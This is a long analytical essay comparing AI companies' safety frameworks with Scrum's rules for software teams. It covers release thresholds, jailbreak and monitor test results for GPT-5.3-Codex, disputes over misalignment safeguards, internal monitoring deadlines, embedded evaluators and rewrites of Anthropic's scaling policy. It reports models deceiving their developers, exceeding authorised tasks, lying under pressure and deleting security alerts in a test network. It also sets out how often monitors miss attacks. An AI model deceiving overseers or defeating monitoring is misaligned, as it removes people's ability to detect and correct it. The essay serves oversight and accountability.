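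Risk tolerance is the part that developers could most easily improve. A company can decide how much danger is acceptable before it knows how to measure that danger, just as a city can decide how much flood risk it will accept before its engineers finish modelling the river. Publishing a figure such as one in 100,000 would let outsiders see if the company later accepted more risk. Developers could fairly object that such a figure suggests a precision they don't have, but they could also state how uncertain their estimates are. According to Stelling and colleagues, no company documents how it sets its tolerance, and almost none mentions seeking outside advice on it, though neither would require any advance in testing.

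The most reasonable conclusion is that measurement problems are the main reason for missing margins and part of the reason for vague thresholds, while missing tolerances are mostly a choice by developers.

### The price of a wrong estimate

When a Scrum team underestimates the work in a Sprint, it usually has to work some overtime or leave a feature unfinished. It also gets many chances to improve, because with two-week Sprints it estimates broadly similar work 26 times a year. An AI developer assesses far fewer models, and each new one may have abilities that the last one lacked, so past estimates are less useful for assessing the next model.

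Overestimating a model is expensive too. OpenAI reported "great cost and delays" from the stricter security it introduced in August, and it estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing power used by the monitored work. If Astra had turned out to be less capable, OpenAI would have wasted some of that money, but it could have relaxed the controls the following week.

A developer may not be able to undo the harm from underestimating a model's capabilities. OpenAI tracks a danger under its framework only if the harm would be immediate or could not feasibly be repaired. The thresholds therefore exist for cases in which a developer can't count on noticing its mistake and correcting it in the next round. In July the damage was limited, but Hugging Face, which had no part in OpenAI's test, still had to contain the intrusion and work out what the models had done.

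## Quality assurance: safeguards and the conditions for release

All ten German teams ran automated tests, but only one had a Definition of Done in Scrum's sense. The other nine could find faults in their software but had no shared standard for deciding whether it was good enough to hand over. If the clinics' appointment system passes 195 of its 200 tests, a team without such a standard has to argue, usually close to the deadline, about whether the five failures should delay the handover.

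A release condition sets the standard an AI model must meet before release, much as the Definition of Done sets the standard an item in a Sprint must meet before it counts as finished. To check whether a company has met a release condition, a reader needs to know which safeguards the condition requires, how the company measures whether they work, and who decides that the results are good enough.

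### From "sufficiently minimize" to a decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out a procedure for judging whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Staff first list the plausible ways a release could lead to such harm. For each one, they choose safeguards, a way to measure how well each safeguard works, and "an efficacy threshold" it must reach. They put this into a Safeguards Report, along with the remaining risk and any weaknesses in the evidence. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend the release, ask for more tests or find the safeguards insufficient, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

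Suppose staff worry that criminals could use a model to break into hospital networks. They rely on a monitor that blocks attack code, and require it to catch 990 of 1,000 harmful test requests. If it catches only 960, they have to improve the monitor, add another safeguard or argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. An outsider who knew the target could ask which of these they did.

OpenAI doesn't publish such targets in the framework. An appendix suggests possible measurements, such as how quickly the company fixes a known jailbreak (a trick that makes a model give help it should refuse), but OpenAI warns against treating the list as a checklist. A 2025 critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, calls the High standard "super vague" because it is unclear how much assurance would be enough. That is a fair criticism of the public text, but OpenAI's internal practice may be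 stricter, since staff are supposed to set a threshold for every safeguard.

OpenAI may also relax its required safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that this doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Scrum has no similar rule allowing a team to lower its Definition of Done because a competitor's software is buggy.

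Other companies are no more precise. Stelling and colleagues want each framework to state how well safeguards must work once a model reaches a certain test score. No company scores above 10% for setting measurable targets of this kind. The median for risk treatment as a whole is higher, so companies are better at naming safeguards than at committing to how well they must work. The median score for measures against loss of control, in which a model escapes its developer's oversight, is 6%, and most companies describe open research questions instead of measures. No company promises not to interfere with what outside evaluators find.

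### GPT-5.3-Codex and its jailbreaks

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) says that the model passed the warning scores on all three of OpenAI's cyberattack tests. OpenAI had no definitive proof that the model had reached the High level but couldn't rule it out, so it applied the safeguards.

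Most of these safeguards were meant to prevent misuse. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests, and a second model monitored conversations for signs of an attack. The company could restrict suspicious accounts, and frequent users of the riskier abilities had to verify their identity. Staff and outsiders tested the protections thoroughly.

| Test of the safeguards | Result |
|---|---|
| Testers spent 1,375 hours looking for a jailbreak that works on every harmful request in a set of six | 6 complete jailbreaks and 14 partial ones |
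| Testers spent 2,151 hours looking for harmful exchanges that the monitor misses | 132 confirmed misses |
| The monitor judged examples chosen for their difficulty | It caught 77.8% of the risky requests and 88.8% of the risky answers |
| The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, spent about 10 hours attacking the model and monitor | One jailbreak that succeeded on 77.8% of harmful requests within 200 attempts each |

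OpenAI decided not to delay the release over the complete jailbreaks its testers had found, and to fix them afterwards. The Safety Advisory Group found that the safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. The company mainly argued that jailbreaks are hard to find, monitoring can still catch users who find one, and staff can quickly fix any that become public.

The British result weakens the claim about difficulty, although those testers were experts with early access. It matters less for the claim about monitoring. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, a 77.8% success rate within 200 attempts would correspond to about 0.75% per attempt (1 − 0.222^(1/200)). An attacker would fail many times before succeeding, and each failure would give OpenAI a chance to notice the account. But the monitor raises many false alarms. On the difficult examples, only 24.1% of the answers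 it flagged were risky, and OpenAI acknowledges that reviewers could be slow to find the real attackers among the false alarms.

The release may well have been reasonable, but outsiders can't tell which results would have prevented it, because OpenAI published the scores without the threshold for release. It didn't say, for example, whether twelve complete jailbreaks or a monitor that caught only 60% of risky requests would have stopped the release. Similarly, the German teams that tested their software without a Definition of Done didn't specify which results would be good enough.

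### The clause about misaligned models

The public dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned safeguards in case the model deceived its developers or worked against them. When its own staff use a model with High cyber ability on a large scale, OpenAI requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" and refers to an appendix for the details. This requirement applies even if OpenAI never sells the model.

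In its defence against the Midas Project, OpenAI reads the framework as requiring these safeguards only for models with long-range autonomy. The framework defines this as the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for a severe attack.

OpenAI's reading has some basis in the text. The words "in conjunction with" appear in the framework's description of the risks, in the column next to the requirement. OpenAI warns there that a model with long-range autonomy might bypass the systems that confine and monitor it. The requirements are in a column headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", so one could argue that a safeguard is necessary only when the risk beside it exists.

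Three other features of the text support the critics. First, the requirement contains no condition about autonomy. Second, the long-range autonomy row of another table calls for a safeguards report on misalignment whenever a model is High or Critical in any tracked area. That column is headed "Potential response", which gives OpenAI some room, but the trigger is the model's capability level. Third, the appendix that the clause cites includes "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments a company can use to show that it has met the standard. There would be little reason to include this argument if the requirement didn't apply to models without autonomy.

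The critics' reading is therefore the better one. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, quotes Nathan Calvin of Encode, who also found the wording clear. Even on this reading, OpenAI could have complied by showing that the model couldn't act alone for long enough to cause severe harm, so the quality of its evidence on autonomy matters on both readings.

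The evidence on whether the model had long-range autonomy was mixed. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not demonstrated it on substitute tests and that internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, agreed. In the system card, however, OpenAI admitted that it had no robust tests for this ability. Irregular, an outside security laboratory, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of complex, multi-stage attacks, which supports OpenAI's claim. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours.

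In one of OpenAI's simulated networks, the model also set off security alerts, found a key in a log file and used the key to delete the alerts. This shows some of the ability to defeat monitoring that is described as a risk in the framework. Because the testers had assigned the attack, it is not evidence of whether the model would turn against OpenAI on its own initiative.

OpenAI also treated the model as High in cyber ability because it could not rule that level out, but treated it as not autonomous despite lacking a robust test for autonomy. The same caution about autonomy would have required the extra safeguards, and OpenAI conceded that its internal monitoring wasn't good enough to serve as one. That monitoring reviewed the model's activity after the fact, so it could not prevent harm.

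OpenAI's internal use of GPT-5.3-Codex was probably a breach if the critics read the requirement correctly. Their reading remains disputed because nobody with the authority to settle what the requirement means has done so, although the California law could eventually bring the case before a court. OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by adding the words about autonomy to the requirement before it used the model.

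### A 50% limit on lying

xAI's 50% limit on lying in the MASK test needs far less interpretation. MASK puts models under pressure to lie, so a score of 50% doesn't mean that a model lies in half of its ordinary conversations. xAI runs the test itself and compares the result with the limit. No committee has to decide what "sufficient" means.

xAI argued that the limit didn't apply to Grok Code Fast 1, a coding model. Gallagher replies that dishonesty may be more dangerous in a model that acts on a user's behalf, as coding models often do. She mentions no exception in the framework and classes the release as a case of ignoring the rules. xAI may have had a good argument for exempting coding models, but it needed to write the exemption into the framework before the release. Otherwise, a developer can respond to any failed test by saying the test never applied, much as a Scrum team can delete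 an acceptance criterion on the last day of a Sprint.

The later Grok 4.1 Thinking scored 49%. Gallagher calls this an "honesty rate" just below the threshold, but the threshold limits lying, so the figure is presumably the share of lies. If it were the share of honest answers, the model might have lied up to 51% of the time and exceeded the limit.

Chance matters much more for this model than for Grok Code Fast 1. Suppose a test contains 1,000 questions and a model's true rate of lying is 50%. The standard error, which measures how far results typically vary by chance, is

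√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 0.016, or 1.6 percentage points.

About 95% of results would then fall between 46.9% and 53.1%. Grok Code Fast 1's score of 71.9% is almost fourteen standard errors above the limit, so chance cannot explain it. Even with 100 questions, the score would be more than four standard errors above the limit.

On a test of 1,000 questions, a score of 49% is less than one standard error below the 50% limit. A model that really lied 51% of the time would score 49% or lower in about one attempt in ten. Distinguishing 49% from 50% with the usual 95% confidence would take about 9,600 questions.

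If 49% is the share of lies, Grok 4.1 Thinking met xAI's limit, which applies to the measured score. But the limit leaves no margin for sampling error. To be reasonably sure that the true rate is below 50%, a developer using 1,000 questions would need to require a score below about 47%. It would also need to decide in advance how many versions of a model it may test. If it tests three versions that each have a 50% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, even if none is more honest than the others.

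### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a successor to its first Critical model, because of the model's behaviour in tests. Reuters reported the decision on 28 September in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Saachi Jain, the head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, it showed more deception and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

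OpenAI had a standard, tested the model against it and accepted the result, though doing so had drawbacks. This alone doesn't show whether OpenAI followed its framework. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI can argue that a model is safe because it has shown "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception or scheming. But it can also rely on other arguments, for example that monitors would stop a harmful action or that the model lacks the access it would need. A poor result in an alignment test therefore blocks a release only if the remaining safeguards are insufficient. The Safety Advisory Group assesses whether they are, and the leadership decides.

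The public accounts of the shelving mention company standards but no such finding under the framework. By contrast, when OpenAI slowed development of the first Astra model in August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) described the slowdown as required by the framework.

OpenAI had also begun to set stricter rules elsewhere. In August, it announced that it now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training and needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". On the day of the Reuters report, it published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that no large reinforcement learning run should continue without structured safety documentation. A framework to codify these practices was still in preparation.

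OpenAI most likely applied an internal standard stricter than its published one. The framework permitted the decision and may have required it, but the public evidence doesn't establish that it did. A stricter internal standard reflects well on the company's conduct in September but is less useful for predicting its next decision, because outsiders don't know what score GPT-6.1 Astra needed and couldn't tell if OpenAI lowered the requirement for a later model. The company released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, as the writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* (2026).

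OpenAI may also have had commercial reasons not to release the model. Customers don't want an agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so OpenAI had less to gain from releasing this model than from releasing one that was dangerous only in the hands of criminals. A software team without a Definition of Done can likewise refuse to ship a bad feature, perhaps because one experienced tester objects. The clinics benefit, but they depend on that tester being there for the next release.

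### Monitoring inside the company

In February OpenAI's internal monitoring could only detect problems after they had happened. By August, following the Hugging Face incident, the company had built a stricter system. According to OpenAI, detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text that a model produces in one step. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which check the model's tool use, the available reasoning and the whole sequence of events for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

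The company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system detecting suspicious activity. If the model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm.

OpenAI previously focused its monitoring on internal use of its strongest models and on its largest training runs. It now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and all evaluations in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, and for every use of Astra with tools.

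These rules are much easier to check than "sufficiently minimize". A reviewer with access to the logs could pick fifty alerts at random and check how many the system issued within half an hour, and whether the teams paused the activity when they were unsure. But the deadlines apply only after the detectors flag something, so they don't measure how much the detectors miss. A model that acts quickly can also do a great deal in an hour. A complete standard would also include a minimum detection rate, such as catching 95% of simulated break-ins. OpenAI announced the deadlines in a blog post, so it could drop them later without changing the framework.

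OpenAI's estimate of a 20% overhead applies only to the computing work it monitors, and the overhead varies a lot between types of work. If the monitored work takes 1,000 hours of processor time, monitoring adds about 200. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company as telling reporters that the safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though the incident had shown how urgent they were. If so, OpenAI has less reason to relax the safeguards as memories of the incident fade, but the overhead will still tempt it to monitor less.

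### Assessors inside OpenAI

In these cases, everyone who judged the safeguards sufficient worked for the developer. Outsiders tested GPT-5.3-Codex, but OpenAI commits to outside tests of capabilities and safeguards only when it decides that a release warrants them.

On 16 November 2026 OpenAI announced a closer form of outside review in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Staff from four organisations will work within OpenAI and see material that outside evaluators normally can't. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* give the terms of two of these projects. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) collects the details of all four.

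| Organisation | What it will examine | Arrangements |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Results mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning | METR sets its priorities within the agreed access |
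| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December, without payment |

Transluce's project could be especially useful for judging decisions like the one on GPT-6.1 Astra. A model can pass OpenAI's alignment tests and still be unsafe if the tests miss certain kinds of deception. METR and OpenAI have also reached a preliminary agreement on a separate assessment of the monitoring system.

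The terms limit what the public will learn. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the disputed clause in the Codex case was about internal use. OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more access, and it can ask Transluce to remove confidential information from its report. Apollo Research has a similar arrangement, but OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

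Some of these limits are reasonable. An assessor who publishes a working jailbreak before the company has fixed it helps attackers. The principles OpenAI proposed in September include time for repairs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). The agreements also make interference easier to detect. Both organisations may say publicly if redactions affected their conclusions, and Transluce will list the access it requested and what OpenAI refused. Transluce's unredacted findings go to the Safety and Security Committee. These terms fall short of a promise not to interfere, but readers will at least know where evidence is missing.

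OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged on 12 September to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme but concludes that it doesn't meet the pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports the same complaint from many safety researchers, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's. Altman's pledge was not part of the Preparedness Framework, so the shortfall doesn't breach the framework. OpenAI could still keep the pledge later, and it intends to give Transluce broader access for a fuller assessment in early 2027.

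The assessors have no vote on releases. If Transluce finds in December that OpenAI's tests overlook a serious form of deception, it can report this to the company's executives and the board's committee, but the leadership still decides whether to release the next model.

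## Schedules, reports and lists of risks

The ten German teams mostly kept Scrum's schedule and its list of work. If AI developers behaved the same way, they would test at regular intervals, publish their reports on time and maintain their lists of risks, even where they followed their rules on roles, estimates and safeguards loosely.

### The same few risks

AI developers' lists of risks look similar. Stelling and colleagues studied twelve companies, nine of which monitor two to four areas, usually chosen from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control over the model. Only Google DeepMind covers all four, but OpenAI scores higher for coverage (63% against Google DeepMind's 43%) because it divides the risks of autonomous models into narrower ones, such as a model hiding its abilities during a test.

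The lists could be similar because the companies agree about the worst dangers or because they copied one another. Their reasons for leaving risks out would help show which, but only Anthropic, OpenAI and G42 score above 10% for giving any. OpenAI and Meta say a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe and new to be included, and its harm must be either immediate or irreparable. Neither explains which of these conditions the excluded risks fail to meet.

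The clinics' Product Owner always has a Product Backlog, but its contents change every fortnight as patients ask for things nobody had thought of. AI developers have lists of risks but almost no procedure for adding to them. None of the twelve companies scores above 10% for looking for kinds of risk it doesn't yet know about, and nearly all score 0%. Amazon and G42 suggest that attacks by testers might reveal such risks, and Nvidia says it may test for "emerging risks", but no company describes a process for finding them. Nine also score 10% or less for monitoring for new risks after release.

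A developer can list a risk and still overlook some of the places where it arises. Anthropic has long tracked biological weapons, yet it left its filters against them off on the platforms where paid contractors give feedback on its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic had not considered these platforms in its February 2026 report on risks, and that in August it raised its assessment of the risk in February from "very low" to "low". The company thought the gap very unlikely to have caused real-world danger, partly because most of the conversations were short, but it also concluded that other such gaps were now more likely.

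### How often to test

Seven of the twelve companies score 10% or less for committing to a testing schedule. Outsiders can't tell whether these companies test late, because the companies have set no test dates. Naver, a South Korean internet company, scores 90% for its schedule, although its framework scores only 10% overall. Naver promises to test every three months or whenever performance increases sixfold.

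Anthropic scored 100% because it was the only company to set both a time limit and a limit on growth in computing power. Under the policy that Stelling and colleagues assessed, a new round of tests was due after six months of improvements to a trained model, or after a fourfold increase in "effective compute", which counts better methods as well as more computing power. The compute limit matters when a developer scales up quickly and could build a much stronger model in two months, while the time limit matters when a developer trains nothing new for half a year but gives its existing model better tools.

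Anthropic explains in the changelog of its safety policy that testing every three months had forced teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones, and that it had still once finished three days late. When a Scrum team runs out of time, it leaves an item unfinished, and everyone at the Sprint Review can see this. But if an AI developer drops part of a test to meet a deadline, outsiders will see only that the test was on time.

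The 100% score is also out of date. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic still listed as current on 2 December 2026, sets an interval for Risk Reports but no separate interval for tests. Each report must include test results for every model it covers, so the interval for reports indirectly sets one for tests.

### When a new model needs a new assessment

Some rules require a new assessment when the model changes, regardless of the date. According to Gallagher, in its Frontier Safety Framework Google commits to run evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance".

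On 12 February 2026 Google released an updated version of Deep Think, a reasoning mode for Gemini 3. It scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning; Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. A spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro, so the evaluations of that model applied. When the group asked again, Google added that it had "conducted additional safety evaluations" and that these had shown Deep Think was safe to release.

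The following week, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with a separate model card. Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had already been running on this new model. If so, the public used an unannounced model for seven days while Google pointed to tests of its predecessor. The timing supports this suspicion, but it is only circumstantial evidence.

The test scores also overstate the update's effect. Gallagher compares the new Deep Think with Gemini 3 Pro, not with the previous Deep Think, so part of the 53.5-point difference may come from the reasoning mode. A model can also get better at abstract puzzles without becoming more useful to someone building a weapon. But Google's rule covers any material increase in performance, not only in dangerous areas, and it would be hard to call this increase immaterial.

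Google's second answer is the better defence. The rule that Gallagher quotes requires Google to run evaluations, and Google says it ran some. If these were the tests its framework calls for, Google kept its commitment but didn't give the public the results. Otherwise, the release was a breach. The public statements don't show which tests Google ran, so whether it breached its commitment remains disputed.

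A similar dispute arose in April over Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic decided not to make the model generally available because its abilities had increased so much, and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) required the company to publish a discussion of the risks when it "publicly" deployed a model significantly more capable than those in its latest Risk Report. Anthropic published one on 7 April, the day it announced the model. The forum post *Anthropic did not publish a “risk discussion” of Mythos*, which quotes the company's documents at length, argues that this was probably too late.

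The dates are well supported, because Anthropic wrote in its announcement that many partners had already used the model "for several weeks". It is unclear whether giving them access was a public deployment, a term that Anthropic had not defined. One commenter on the post thought the term naturally meant a release that any member of the public could use. On that reading, Anthropic published its discussion before it was required to.

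However, Anthropic cited this rule in the system card when it explained how it reached its decision, so it seems to have regarded the April release, to its launch partners and more than 40 other organisations, as public. The launch partners included Apple, Google and Microsoft, and it is hard to see why giving companies of that size access would count as public only once others joined them. The critics have a somewhat stronger case, but this reading is also disputed.

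The post's author is less sure whether Anthropic broke a second rule. That rule gave Anthropic 30 days to publish a discussion after "determining" that a model in internal use posed significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic began using Mythos Preview internally on 24 February, 42 days before it published. But the 30 days start only when Anthropic makes the determination, and it set no deadline for doing so. A two-week Sprint would be similarly open-ended if the two weeks started only when the team decided that the Sprint had begun. Anthropic also judged the overall risk from misalignment to be "very low, but higher than for previous models", which may not count as a significant increase.

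Anthropic revised its rules on such updates in May. Under version 3.4, the 30 days still start when the company makes its own determination, and the rules don't define public deployment.

### Reports with a due date

It is easier to tell whether a promise has been kept when it has a date. Under the Seoul commitments, frameworks were due by February 2025. xAI had only a draft by then, which Gallagher describes as largely placeholders, and published a fuller version in August, six months late. Six other companies, including Mistral and Zhipu, had still not published a framework when Stelling and colleagues made their assessment. The German teams were much better at keeping to their Sprints.

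xAI's release of Grok 4 without a model card may not have been a breach, since its framework was still a draft, but nobody needed inside information to notice that the card was missing.

Anthropic has so far kept to its schedule of publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. It published the first in February 2026, as part of the policy that took effect on the 24th. The second, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), was out by 14 August, when SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) covered it. Counting from 24 February, Anthropic met the six-month limit with at least ten days to spare. The third is due by mid-February 2027. One interval is a short record, but Anthropic has also published several extra reports on how its models behave, including *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) in October.

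A punctual report can still leave out recent models. Since July, Anthropic has allowed its reports to describe its models as they stood up to 30 days before publication. It says this makes it easier to write a thorough report without last-minute changes. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, refers to the "July 15th models" in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). This suggests that the August report used nearly all of the 30 days.

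If so, a model that Anthropic released on 16 July might not appear in a Risk Report until mid-February, about seven months later. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis sooner only if it judges the model significantly more capable or dangerous than those it has already analysed. Whether the gap matters therefore depends on the same kind of judgment that caused the dispute over Mythos Preview.

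Independent opinions of the August report took longer to appear. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), the first of METR's two reviews, came out on 20 October, nearly ten weeks after the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. In the second review, published on 5 November, METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from automated research was low, but thought the models might already have crossed an early warning threshold. In September, readers could tell that the report was on time, but not that experts with access to a private version disagreed with part of it.

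The reports have still told the public a good deal. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he was wrong to be sceptical of them at first, because Anthropic disclosed a lot of new and sometimes alarming information that it could have withheld. GovAI, a research organisation, also considers them valuable in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, but points out that they rely largely on what the company reports about itself.

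### Why lateness is easy to see

AI developers do not clearly follow their routines better than the rest of their frameworks. Their lists of risks are similar, but there is almost no way to add to them. Most companies have no testing schedule to follow, and their record on publishing frameworks and reports is mixed. The Scrum finding applies best to Anthropic's Risk Reports, probably because they are the most like a Sprint, with a six-month deadline that is fixed whatever anyone at the company thinks of its latest model. Google's rule on updates and Anthropic's rule on public deployment apply only after someone at the company decides that a change is "material" or a release "public", and that person's colleagues are usually waiting to launch.

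Outsiders can tell that a report is late by comparing its publication date with the date the developer promised. To find out whether a monitor catches enough attacks, they would need test results, system logs and probably the model itself. Missed deadlines will therefore be overrepresented among known failures compared with weak safeguards, and a list of public cases can't show which is more common. A developer short of time also has more reason to shorten a test than to publish its report late, because readers would notice the delay immediately.

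According to the Mythos post, the delay itself hardly matters for the largest risks but is still worth taking seriously, because a company that struggles with an easy checklist will probably struggle with harder judgments under the same time pressure. The concern is reasonable, but one disputed deadline is weak evidence that Anthropic has this problem.

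## Changes to the framework itself

An AI developer can rewrite its own safety framework. If Anthropic expects to miss a deadline in its policy, for example, it can publish a new version with a later deadline and comply with that from then on. A Scrum team that finds the rules too hard can break them or stop calling its work Scrum, but it can't rewrite the Scrum Guide.

Some rewrites are sensible, because a rule that nobody can apply offers no protection. But a developer could follow every version of its framework and still promise less each year. To notice this, a reader has to compare the versions with each other, as well as comparing the developer's conduct with the version in force.

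### How to compare two versions

A reader can compare two versions of a framework by listing every commitment in the older one and marking each as kept, strengthened, weakened or removed in the newer one, with any new commitments added at the end. Verbs need particular attention because changing "we will" to "we may" can remove a commitment. The reader can then look for the company's stated reason for the changes and check whether it was about to release a model that the old wording would have affected.

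Anthropic made a small change of this kind on 14 May 2025. Its stricter security standard, ASL-3, already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the thieves it was meant to stop. The revision excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not they worked for a state. Anthropic explained in its changelog that the biological danger came mainly from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause this than a theft by one of the few employees capable of it.

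Anthropic weakened the commitment in the same month that it first activated the ASL-3 safeguards, and it gave a specific reason for the change. The reason may well be correct, and outside experts can judge it, but they should read it closely because of the timing.

A company's changelog is a good place to start, but its headings can omit commitments the company has dropped. In March 2025, Anthropic listed a change called "Iterative Commitment", a promise to reconsider all its capability thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The same entry records that the company had dropped an older commitment to define the tests for the next safety level by the time it developed models at the current one.

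### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opens with a promise not to build or release models that could cause a catastrophe without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. This implied that Anthropic would pause if it couldn't build the safeguards in time. Version 3.0, from 24 February 2026, does not include this promise. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

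The table lists the main changes, most of which GovAI identified in its comparison of the two versions.

| Subject | Before version 3.0 | Version 3.0 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pausing | No training or release without adequate safeguards | A duty to delay only in two situations that depend on competitors | Removed as a unilateral commitment |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Anthropic will maintain or improve them | Kept |
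| Security strong enough to stop state-backed thieves | Required at higher capability levels | A recommendation to the industry | Weakened |
| Models that can do an entry-level researcher's job | Anthropic had to argue that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level | No such threshold | Removed |
| Radiological and nuclear weapons | Covered | Not covered | Removed |
| Sabotage by a model with access to sensitive systems | No separate category | A separate category | Strengthened |
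| Public assessment of overall risk | No regular report | A Risk Report every three to six months | New |
| Plans for better safeguards | No public list of goals | A Frontier Safety Roadmap | New |

Most of the losses in the rewrite concern what Anthropic must do about a dangerous model, while most of the gains concern what it must tell people, so counting the rows would be a poor way to judge it. Anthropic can tell the public in a Risk Report that a risk is high and still release the model. GovAI expects a report of an unacceptable risk to cause much less alarm than a pause would. Anthropic weakened its promises about future models, but GovAI emphasises that the company didn't lower any safeguard already in place.

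The Roadmap's goals include keeping central logs of all critical development work and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or models. Anthropic calls these goals "not hard commitments", so missing one isn't a breach. But the company must publish updates on whether it has met them, and it keeps old Roadmaps online. It also says it will "strive to avoid" making goals easier simply because it can't reach them. Readers will be able to check this by comparing successive Roadmaps.

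Version 3.0 also introduced external review of Risk Reports, but Anthropic has to complete a review only if a model is "highly capable" and the public report is "significantly redacted". A model is "highly capable" only if it could automate or dramatically speed up the work of large, leading research teams. Anthropic's own executives, board or Long-Term Benefit Trust decide whether the redactions are significant.

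Anthropic began using Claude Mythos Preview internally on the day version 3.0 of its policy took effect. Version 2.2 would have required a written case that the risks were acceptable if the model could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Version 3.0 dropped that requirement, so Anthropic never had to decide publicly whether Mythos Preview had crossed the old threshold. The timing doesn't show that Anthropic rewrote the policy for this model, since a complete rewrite takes a long time to prepare.

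### From version 3.0 to version 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four more times by 8 July. These revisions were much smaller, and they didn't all go in the same direction.

| Version | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 (2 April) | Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing even where the policy doesn't require a delay | Slightly strengthened |
| 3.2 (29 April) | The Trust may request external reviews and must approve the reviewers | Strengthened |
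| 3.3 (26 May) | A new definition of dangerous help with novel biological and chemical weapons | Mixed |
| 3.4 (8 July) | Anthropic must disclose that it has made each redaction | Strengthened |
| 3.4 (8 July) | Complete Risk Reports go to at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff | Weakened |
| 3.4 (8 July) | A new definition of automated AI research | Mixed |

Anthropic wrote in its changelog that it revised the weapons threshold in May "to better track the threat model of concern". The new threshold covers more weapons but requires more of the model. Previously, the weapons had to threaten damage "far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19, whereas damage comparable to COVID-19 is now enough. The model previously had to "significantly help" a team, but now it must be able to replace scarce experts, of whom there might be only hundreds in the world. A model that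 saved such a team a year of work but still left it needing one of those experts could have crossed the old threshold but not the new one.

The definition of automated AI research has been the hardest to settle. Under version 3.4, a model crosses the threshold if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI causes a "dramatic acceleration" of progress. The second condition requires progress at double the normal rate. In Anthropic's example, if AI normally improves ninefold in a year, doubling the rate means two years of improvement in one, or 81-fold (9 × 9).

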